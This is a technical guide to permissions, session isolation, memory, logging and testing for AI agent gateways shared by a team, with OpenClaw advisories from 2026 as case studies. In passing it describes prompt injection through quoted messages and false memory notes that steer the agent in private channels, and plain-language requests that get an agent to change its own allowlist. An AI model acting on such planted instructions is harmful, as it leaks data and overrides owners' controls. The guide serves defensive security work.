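Group chats have their own sessions unless the owner uses the `groupScope` setting to send them to the main one. If Ana did that with the team channel and left private messages on the default setting, the model's context would include her private conversations when it answered Dev in public.

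Separate sessions also need limits on tools. OpenClaw stores all of an agent's current sessions in one database on the gateway's computer. If Dev can have the agent run commands there, he can probably have it read Ana's conversation from that database.

### Quoted and earlier messages

When somebody mentions an agent in a group, the gateway often adds text that the person didn't write, such as the message they are replying to or the earlier part of the thread. OpenClaw's allowlists don't restrict this text by default. A separate setting, `contextVisibility`, does, and OpenClaw gives it three values:

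- `all`, the default, keeps everything.
- `allowlist` keeps only text from people on the allowlist.
- `allowlist_quote` does the same but also keeps the one message the sender is replying to, whoever wrote it.

Suppose the finance colleague, who isn't on the allowlist, writes that the prices in a mailing are wrong. Ana replies to her message and asks the agent to check. Under `allowlist`, the model receives Ana's question but not the message she replied to. The `allowlist_quote` setting adds that message but still excludes the colleague's other messages.

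The setting filters text by who wrote it, regardless of who will read the reply. It can keep an outsider's planted instructions away from the model, but it won't keep Ana's secrets from Dev. If all four people are on the allowlist, the setting removes nothing they write. OpenClaw's developers don't consider it a security failure in itself if the model sees text from people who aren't on the list.

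In Claude Tag, Anthropic used to withhold from the model any replies written by people who aren't allowed to use the agent, but now includes them as context only. The model therefore receives useful warnings, but it could also receive a malicious instruction, which it has to identify and not act on. Ana might accept that risk in a channel of colleagues, but withholding the replies is safer in a channel that strangers can join.

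### Sharing a whole conversation

Elastic, a search software company, attaches permissions to each conversation. Its *Update a conversation's access control* describes two modes, available as a technical preview from version 9.6.0. Anyone with access to the agent can read and continue a public conversation. The owner and up to 100 listed members can read and continue a private one, but those members also need access to the agent.

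Only the owner can change these settings. Anyone else who tries gets the same "not found" response they would get for a conversation that doesn't exist, so a stranger can't use the error to find out what Ana has been discussing.

The only role is "member", which lets a person both read a conversation and write in it. Ana therefore can't give Dev read access alone, even though her table of rights treats reading and writing as separate operations.

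Sharing a conversation also shares its earlier messages. If Ana asks about document 9 and then adds Chloe, Chloe can read the answers even though she can't open the document. Ana should instead start a new conversation and copy over what Chloe needs. She should also send the complete list of participants whenever she adds someone, because each update replaces the old list. If she submits only Chloe's name, Ben loses his access.

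### What the agent remembers

Many agents also save notes for later conversations, and a note can reach people who never saw its source. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag organises its memory by channel rather than by person, with separate notes for each channel and each one-to-one chat. It can also save workspace notes from public channels, and it reads those notes in every channel, including private ones.

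Suppose Chloe mentions in a public sales channel that a client wants a 20% discount. If the agent saves this as a workspace note, it can repeat the information to a colleague who has never opened the channel. He could have joined the channel and read her message, so she hasn't lost any formal protection, but she may not have expected the agent to share it with the rest of the company.

Notes from private channels don't spread this way, which protects those channels' secrets. The channels are less protected from false information, because anyone in a public channel can ask the agent to save a workspace note. If the note is false, it could influence the agent's answers in a private channel whose members don't know where the note came from.

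When a private channel becomes public, its private notes now stay with it and the agent goes on using them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that new sessions would stop reading those notes. Before opening a private channel, Ana should ask the agent to list its notes and remove any that newcomers shouldn't see. If a public channel becomes private, workspace notes saved while it was public remain available everywhere.

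Claude Tag can also read transcripts of earlier sessions in a channel. These transcripts keep deleted messages, and according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, they don't expire automatically during the beta. If Chloe pastes a password into a thread and deletes it a minute later, the agent may still be able to find it months afterwards, so she should change the password.

In OpenClaw, one agent's sessions share a workspace and memory files even when their conversations are separate. If the agent writes "Ana plans to end Dev's contract in June" in a shared file during a private chat with Ana, it may use that note when replying to Dev. An option also lets an agent search its other private conversations for relevant context. The developers intend this option for personal or fully trusted agents, and it is off by default when each sender has a separate session. They recommend using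 a second agent when memories must never mix.

### Deciding what to store

A note should go to the smallest group that needs it:

| Where to store it | What belongs there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| With the person | Preferences, and results of private work | Chloe likes figures in tables |
| With the room | Decisions and habits that everyone there already knows | The team sends quotes on Fridays |
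| Nowhere | Passwords, contents of restricted documents, private remarks, and claims about people's rights | "Ana said Dev may see the budget" |

The agent can save a link to a restricted document instead of its contents. When someone later asks about the document, the gateway checks whether everyone who would see the answer has access to it. A saved sentence such as "the salary budget is $2 million" has no list of permitted readers unless the gateway stores one with it. If the agent needs to save facts from documents, each note should record its source, and the gateway should apply the source's permissions. The agent could then use a note from document 4 to answer Chloe privately, but not in a channel that includes Dev.

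Access rights belong in the gateway's own table. Anyone in a Claude Tag channel can change the channel's memory by talking to the agent, so a note in it that Dev may see the budget is not evidence that Dev has permission.

OpenClaw has incognito sessions for work that should leave no history. The gateway keeps the conversation in the computer's memory and deletes it after 24 hours or at the next restart. The owner has to start these sessions from the control panel, and the agent can still save a file if someone asks it to. If the agent runs through Codex, OpenAI's coding program, Codex also writes the user's messages to a log on disk, which OpenClaw can't prevent.

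### When someone joins or leaves

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have been working in a channel without Dev, and the agent has used documents 1 to 5. Then Ana adds Dev. New replies may use only documents 1 and 2, but the session still holds passages from the other three. The gateway should do four things:

1. Start a new session before the agent answers anyone.
2. Leave out the old conversation and any room notes that came from documents 3 to 5.
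3. Check the audience again before posting the result of a run that was already under way. If the run used documents 3 to 5, send the result privately to the requester.
4. Post a notice, so people understand why the agent has become less helpful.

Claude Tag does much of this when a guest joins, under the "Channel only" setting. Anthropic says the next message from a workspace member in an existing thread restarts that conversation with the reduced access. The agent also posts a notice when the first guest joins a channel where it has been replying, and another when the last guest leaves. Because the conversation doesn't restart until that next message, Ana should test what happens to a long run that finishes just after Dev joins.

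A new session doesn't hide the agent's old replies, which Dev can usually read by scrolling back. Ana should look through them before she adds him, or open a new channel for the project. If she expects contractors to join and leave, she can limit the agent from the start to documents that contractors may read.

When Dev leaves, the agent can use documents 1 to 5 again. The session doesn't need a reset, because Ana, Ben and Chloe may read everything in it. Decisions he contributed to can stay in the room's notes, but after a set period the gateway should delete its notes about him personally. Claude Tag won't do this automatically. When a company deactivates someone's Slack account, Anthropic keeps that person's private conversations, the notes from those conversations and the person's messages in channel transcripts.

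If Dev returns for a second project, the gateway should treat him as a new arrival, because the agent may have used documents 3 to 5 while he was away.

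## Applying and testing the rules on every route

Suppose Ben can reset the agent's session by typing /reset in the channel, clicking a button in the gateway's control panel, or having a script send a request to the gateway's programming interface. The result is the same each time, but different code often receives each request. If the developers check permissions only in the code behind the button, Chloe can't reset the session from the control panel but can still do it from the channel. Ana therefore has to test every route, because the permissions in her table may be enforced on one and not on another.

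### Scopes for programs that connect to the gateway

The control panel, the command line and people's own scripts connect to OpenClaw's gateway directly, without going through a chat service. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists the scopes, or named permissions, that such a program can hold. Three of them cover most operations:

| Scope | What a program with this scope can do |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | See status, logs and sessions without changing them |
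| `operator.write` | Do all of that, send messages and invoke tools |
| `operator.admin` | Do everything, including changing the configuration and installing updates |

In these names, "operator" means anyone who controls the gateway through a program. Chloe's script can hold `operator.read` even though Ana's table lists her only as a member.

A scope determines whether a request reaches the code that carries it out, and that code may require additional access. For example, sending a chat message requires write access, but if the message is `/config set`, the gateway also requires admin access.

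The current version of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten scopes, up from six in an earlier version. One of the additions, `operator.sessions.write`, lets people start and continue their own work and stop their own runs, but only read other people's sessions. This is close to what Ana wants for Dev. She can also define named roles, which limit the scopes a person's programs may hold but never add any.

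Ben's and Chloe's scripts are harder to limit to the access they need. Resetting a session needs admin access, which includes every other scope, so Ana can't let Ben's script reset a session without also letting it change the configuration. Chloe's script needs full write access to steer a colleague's run, and that access also lets it invoke tools across the whole gateway.

None of these limits apply to a program that connects with the gateway's shared password. OpenClaw treats anyone who has the password as fully trusted, and its HTTP interface grants the program the full default set of scopes even if the program requests fewer. Chloe's script should therefore connect under her own identity.

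### Five flaws from March and April 2026

In spring 2026, researchers reported five flaws in which OpenClaw checked a right on one route but not on another, or checked the wrong right. OSV's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026) and *GHSA-5hff-46vh-rxmw* (2026) concern ending a session through the HTTP interface. GitLab's *GHSA-5r8f-96gm-5j6g* (2026) concerns resets, and its *GHSA-vqvg-86cc-cg83* (2026) concerns changes to the allowlist. The fifth is the flaw in /send, the command that turns the agent's replies on or off for a session.

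| Operation | Right the gateway failed to check | Consequence | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | Admin access, or having requested the work | Any program with a valid token could end a session | High, 7.1 | Remote callers can end only work they requested (after 2026.3.24) |
| End a session | Write access | A program with read-only access could end a subagent's session | Medium, 5.3 | Require write access (2026.4.2) |
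| Reset a session by chat message | Admin access | A program with write access could replace the session | High, 7.1 | Require admin access (2026.3.28) |
| Change reply delivery | Owner status | A non-owner could silence the agent, or undo the owner's decision to silence it | Medium, 5.3 | Require owner status (2026.3.24) |
| Change the allowlist by chat message | Admin access | A program with write access could permanently add or remove people | Medium, 6.5 | Require admin access (2026.3.24) |

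The first two flaws were in the same route, and their entries appeared eleven days apart. The repair for the first stopped the gateway from treating every valid token as an administrator's, but a program with read-only access could still end a subagent's session. On the newer version of the severity scale, the ratings differ only in the effect on availability, which is high for the first flaw and low for the second, though a team that lost an hour's work would probably not notice the difference.

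In the reset and allowlist flaws, the programming interface was the safer route. A related OSV entry, *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9*, explains that a program with write access could not change the configuration directly, because the gateway required admin access, but could make the same change by sending a chat command. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) rates that flaw 7.1 (high), while GitLab's entry rates it 6.5 (medium) on the older scale.

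The /send flaw was in the command's own code. According to OSV, OpenClaw had already checked whether the sender was an owner, but the code for /send didn't use the result. One of the project's tests confirmed that a person could be allowed to give commands without being an owner. If Chloe had been on the command list, she could have turned off the agent's replies, and her colleagues might have thought it had crashed.

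An owner who installed version 2026.3.24 as soon as it came out fixed /send and /allowlist but still had the other three flaws.

### Checking where the change happens

The reset, delivery and allowlist flaws have the same cause. Early in processing a message, the gateway marked the sender as authorised, which meant only that the sender could give commands. Later code treated this mark as permission for a specific command that needed a higher right. The first session flaw was similar, because the gateway took a valid token as proof of admin access.

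The remedy is to check the specific right immediately before making the change. OSV calls this a "sink-side" check. For the allowlist, the gateway has to confirm admin access before it edits the list and saves the file. The check then applies whether the request came from a chat command, a button or a script.

OpenClaw's developers had already added such checks to comparable commands, including /config and /plugins, but had missed /allowlist. GitLab's entry recommends checking other chat commands that change something for the same omission. The developers later fixed /reset in version 2026.3.28.

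A developer who has to remember the check for each new command will eventually forget one. A safer design puts it inside the function that saves the allowlist, so that no command can save a change without it:

1. Every route passes the function the sender's verified identity and the requested change.
2. The function looks up whether that person may change the allowlist.
3. If the identity is missing or the person lacks the right, the function refuses and changes nothing.
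4. If the person has the right, the function saves the change and records it.

When the gateway changes its own files, for example during an upgrade, it needs a separate system identity with its own rights. Otherwise a developer may let the function accept requests without an identity, and every route could then use that exception.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. In the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied, the most common structural pattern was separate trust decisions in each layer, and often in each place in the code. They argue that fixing one layer does little to stop attacks that combine several. A shared function can also be wrong, as with OpenClaw's command list, but it gives developers one place to test.

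Checking at the point of change doesn't help if the gateway has already recorded the wrong rights. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes a route for plugins on which a request with read-only access could receive write access before it ran, so a later check for write access would have passed. OSV rates this flaw low, at 2.0, but Ana still has to test what rights a program receives as well as what the gateway does with them.

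### A plan with 120 checks

Ana's table covers four people and ten operations. Testing each combination by chat command, button and programming interface takes 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 requests. The table permits 25 of the 40 combinations, so the gateway should allow 75 requests and refuse 45.

| Person | Requests to allow | Requests to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (owner) | 30 | 0 |
| Ben (operator) | 24 | 6 |
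| Chloe (member) | 12 | 18 |
| Dev (guest) | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 75 | 45 |

She should report the two kinds of result separately, because a gateway with no permission checks would pass 75 of the 120 (62.5%), and one that refused everybody would pass 45.

The expected results should come from the table, not from what the gateway currently does. OpenClaw's Telegram code once had a flaw that admitted people by username, and it passed a test because the test expected that behavior.

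Each person needs a separate test account with their own credentials. If Ana runs every script with the shared password, every script has full access, and the test shows only what that password allows. She should also use a separate gateway with invented data, because some of these checks, if they fail, restart the program or delete a conversation.

On the button route, a missing button doesn't count as a refusal, because the control panel may hide the button from Chloe while the gateway still accepts the request it would have sent. The test has to send that request from her account. If a route has no way to do something, such as approving a tool action, Ana can mark the check as not applicable, but she should repeat it after upgrades in case the new version has one.

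A refusal message isn't enough evidence either, because the gateway might post an error after making the change. Ana has to look at the result. Only seven of the ten operations have a refusal in the table:

| Operation | How a failed refusal would show |
|---|---|
| Steer a run | A test word from Dev's message appears in the result of Ben's run |
| Stop another person's run | Ben's run ends before its last step |
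| Reset the session | The agent no longer knows a made-up fact from earlier in the conversation |
| Approve a tool action | The waiting tool call goes ahead |
| Change session settings | The next run uses a different model |
| Change the allowlist | A new entry appears in the configuration file or among the stored pairing approvals |
| Restart or reconfigure | The program has a new start time, or its configuration file has changed |

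The allowlist needs two comparisons because the flaw in /allowlist let people change both the configuration file and the pairing approvals, which OpenClaw stores separately. GitLab recommends trying to change each with write access, which the gateway should refuse, and with admin access, which it should accept. For /send, OSV recommends testing a sender who may give commands but isn't an owner. This case is easy to miss if the only test accounts belong to the owner and a stranger.

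Ana will probably find differences she can't remove. Ben can't reset a session through OpenClaw's programming interface without admin access, so that check fails even though the gateway works as its developers intended. She should record this as a known exception and have Ben use the channel, because making him an administrator would fix this check but cause several more serious failures.

At a minute each, the 120 checks take two hours by hand, but a script can repeat them after every upgrade. If Ana has time for only some of them, she should start with the 45 that should end in a refusal, because colleagues will complain if they have too little access but may never mention having too much.

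The model is a fourth route. Dev can ask the agent in plain language to restart itself or add somebody to the allowlist, and the agent may have a tool to do so. This adds 40 checks, 15 of which should end in refusal. Ana should try several wordings of each request, because the model may refuse one and accept another. If the software withholds the tool, every wording should fail.

### Strangers, former colleagues, wildcards and interrupted tools

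The table covers four known people and a correctly configured gateway. Several of OpenClaw's flaws appeared only outside those conditions, so Ana needs to run further tests.

An account that isn't on any list should only be able to read the channel. The other nine operations should fail on all three routes, giving 27 refusals. A check is missing if the agent replies to the account, or if the model refers to the account's messages when Ana has chosen to withhold such messages.

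To test the removal of a user, Ana should leave a test account for Dev connected to the control panel, create a scheduled task in his name, and remove him. She should then repeat his requests in the session that was already open. According to OpenClaw, changing someone's role closes their connections immediately. But a person whose role is cleared may still have access, because the gateway then applies any role linked to their GitHub login, or the default role. In OpenClaw's example configuration, the default is a guest who can still start work. If a request from Dev's account succeeds, or his task runs again, the removal was incomplete.

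To test wildcards, Ana puts an asterisk in the list of people who may talk to the agent and repeats the 45 requests that should be refused. All of them should still be refused. She can then remove the command list and the owner list, one at a time, to see the effect of deleting one by accident. When the command list is unset, OpenClaw's fallback will allow many of these requests. She should also enter the channel's identifier in the command list. It should match nobody, although in older versions it matched everyone in the channel.

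The last test needs a harmless script that writes one numbered line to a file every second for a minute. Ben starts it through the agent and sends /stop after 20 seconds.

| Who tries to stop it | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, with the command | The file stops growing before the channel confirms the stop | New lines appear after the confirmation |
| Chloe, with the command | The file reaches 60 lines, and she learns that the run is continuing | The file ends early, or she gets no answer |
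| Chloe, with the plain word "stop" | The same as for the command | The file ends early |
| Ben, when the script has just finished and the agent is answering Dev | Dev still gets his answer | The answer breaks off |

The third row covers the flaw in which OpenClaw acted on a stop phrase without checking who sent it. If the team lets everyone stop every run, Chloe's two rows should have the same expected result as Ben's.

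### What to log

Tests show only how the gateway behaved on the day they ran, so it should also log every request it handles afterward. Each entry should record the time, the sender's account, the route, the right that allowed or blocked the request, the target run and the outcome. For example, if Chloe presses Stop on Ben's mailing, the entry could read "14:03, Chloe's Slack account, button, stop another person's run, mailing 212, refused".

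It is more useful to log which right allowed an action than to log only that the sender was authorised. In the allowlist flaw, an entry reading "authorised: yes" would have looked normal, but one showing that someone had changed the allowlist using the general right to give commands would have revealed the mistake the first time it happened.

The gateway should also log refusals. One refused reset may be a mistake, but ten in a row from the same account suggest that someone is trying to get unauthorized access, or that a colleague needs a permission they don't have.

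OpenClaw keeps a record of agent runs and tool actions by default. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the record leaves out prompts, message texts, tool arguments and results. Ana can therefore see that the agent used its mail tool and whether the call succeeded, but not the mail's text or recipients. This protects private conversations, but she has to look elsewhere to check whether the right client got the right contract.

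By default, OpenClaw's audit log doesn't record messages or who or what started each run, and both matter for a shared agent. *Audit records* notes that turning these settings on doesn't fill in earlier activity, so Ana should do it before she needs the records. Even then, the log won't link a run started with the shared password to a named person.

OpenClaw keeps these records for at most 30 days and 100,000 rows. Each tool action takes two rows, one when it starts and one when it finishes, so an agent that makes more than about 1,600 tool calls a day will reach the row limit before the 30 days are up. A crash or a full queue can also lose entries. OpenClaw's developers warn that "Absence of a row proves nothing", and they recommend an external system for complete archives.

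The record's design also leaves gaps. It covers runs, tool actions and messages, but has no category for changes to the allowlist. Messages that the gateway rejects early may leave no entry, so Chloe's refused /stop might be missing. Ana can track allowlist changes by keeping the configuration file in version control, but that won't show pairing approvals, which she has to export separately.

Slack's audit log can't fill these gaps. For code channels, it records when someone creates or archives the channel, and when the channel's membership, the agent's app or the app's permissions change. It doesn't separately record what the agent does there, such as posting a set of code changes, although people can see those actions in the channel. Work outside Slack, such as sending mail or opening a file, happens on the agent provider's systems.

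The two logs are still useful together. If the Slack log shows that somebody added Dev to a channel on Tuesday, and the gateway log shows that a run for him used the budget folder on Wednesday, Ana knows which change to examine.

Access to the log also needs a limit. In OpenClaw, any program with `operator.read` can read it. The entries replace most personal identifiers with codes, but anyone who can read the underlying database can also read the key and use it to test guesses about which identifiers the codes replace.

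### OpenClaw's security audit command

OpenClaw can check its own configuration with the command `openclaw security audit`. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists its main findings, and the following ones matter most to a team like Ana's:

| Finding | Level |
|---|---|
| A wildcard lets every sender use elevated tools | Critical |
| People in an open group can reach tools for updates, automation or plugins | Critical |
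| People in an open group can run commands or reach files without a sandbox or similar limit | Critical or warning |
| More than 25 entries on the list for elevated tools | Warning |
| Several people's private messages share one session | Warning |
| The gateway appears to have several users but follows the rules for a personal assistant | Warning |
| The gateway accepts names that people can change | Information |
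| The owner has suppressed some findings | Information |

Ana should look at the last row first, because the report may be short only because somebody has hidden the rest. She will probably see the warning about several users every time, since it describes what she is doing, and that makes it tempting to suppress.

OpenClaw advises first fixing open access combined with tools, then exposure to the public internet. With the `--fix` option, the command makes some corrections itself, replacing common open group policies with allowlists, hiding sensitive tool details in logs and tightening file permissions. If Ana hasn't filled in the new allowlist, the agent will ignore the whole channel, so she should check the list straight after running the command.

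The audit examines settings and, with the `--deep` option, also connects to the running gateway and scans plugin code. It doesn't log in as Chloe and try to reset a session. The five flaws were errors in OpenClaw's own code, so an installation with perfect settings could still have been vulnerable to all of them. The published list of audit findings isn't complete, but it has no finding for a missing command list or owner list. Ana needs both the audit, which takes a minute, and her own checks.

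### When to review grants

Ana should review the table whenever someone joins, leaves or changes jobs, and whenever the agent gets a new tool, since someone with the right to "ask" can do more once the agent can send payments. She should also review it after an upgrade, which can add commands or change what a scope includes, as happened when the number of scopes grew from six to ten, and after a stop, a leak or a surprising log entry.

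She also needs to review access regularly, because some changes happen without her noticing. Every four weeks would suit OpenClaw, whose records disappear after 30 days. At each review, she can compare the allowlist with the channel's members, look for temporary grants that should have ended, and check which of their rights people have used. If Ben hasn't changed a session setting in three months, he may not need the right to do so.

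The right to stop runs is an exception. People rarely use it, but removing it for that reason would leave nobody able to act when a mailing goes wrong. For stop and approval rights, Ana should ask whether enough people could still use them when one person is ill and another is travelling.

Someone other than Ana should check her entries. She holds all ten rights, and a mistake in her own account is the hardest for her to notice. Ben can check them in an exported copy of the configuration, without any right to change the original.

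### Generalising from one project

Almost all the flaws in this comparison come from OpenClaw, because it publishes them and many people examine it. Suwansathit and colleagues count 73 advisories in the first wave of reports, from late January to mid-February 2026, then 150 in the second and 247 in the third, which ended in mid-April. They attribute the last increase to a more mature reporting process and a wider group of researchers. A project without advisories may be safer, or it may not have been examined.

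In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied the same project through reports from users and developers. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues with a security label, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described concrete concerns. These contained 521 examples of known types of weakness. Access problems were the largest group, with 184 examples (35.3%).

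That figure is a share of complaints about OpenClaw, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a given gateway has an access flaw. Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and one post could count several times. But the study makes it less likely that access problems stand out only because professional researchers like to look for them.

OpenClaw's advisories may also understate the risk to a team, because they leave out most reports that assume hostile users on one gateway. For Ana, one colleague reading another's conversations could be a serious leak. The /send and /allowlist reports each include an argument that the flaw counts even if the gateway's operators trust each other.

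The frequencies and severity scores are therefore weak evidence about Hermes Agent, Claude Tag or a gateway that Ana's company writes itself. But any program with several levels of permission and several routes to the same operation can have the same underlying flaw, which is accepting a general permission where a specific one is required. A team can run the 120 checks on its own agent without knowing how common the flaw is elsewhere.
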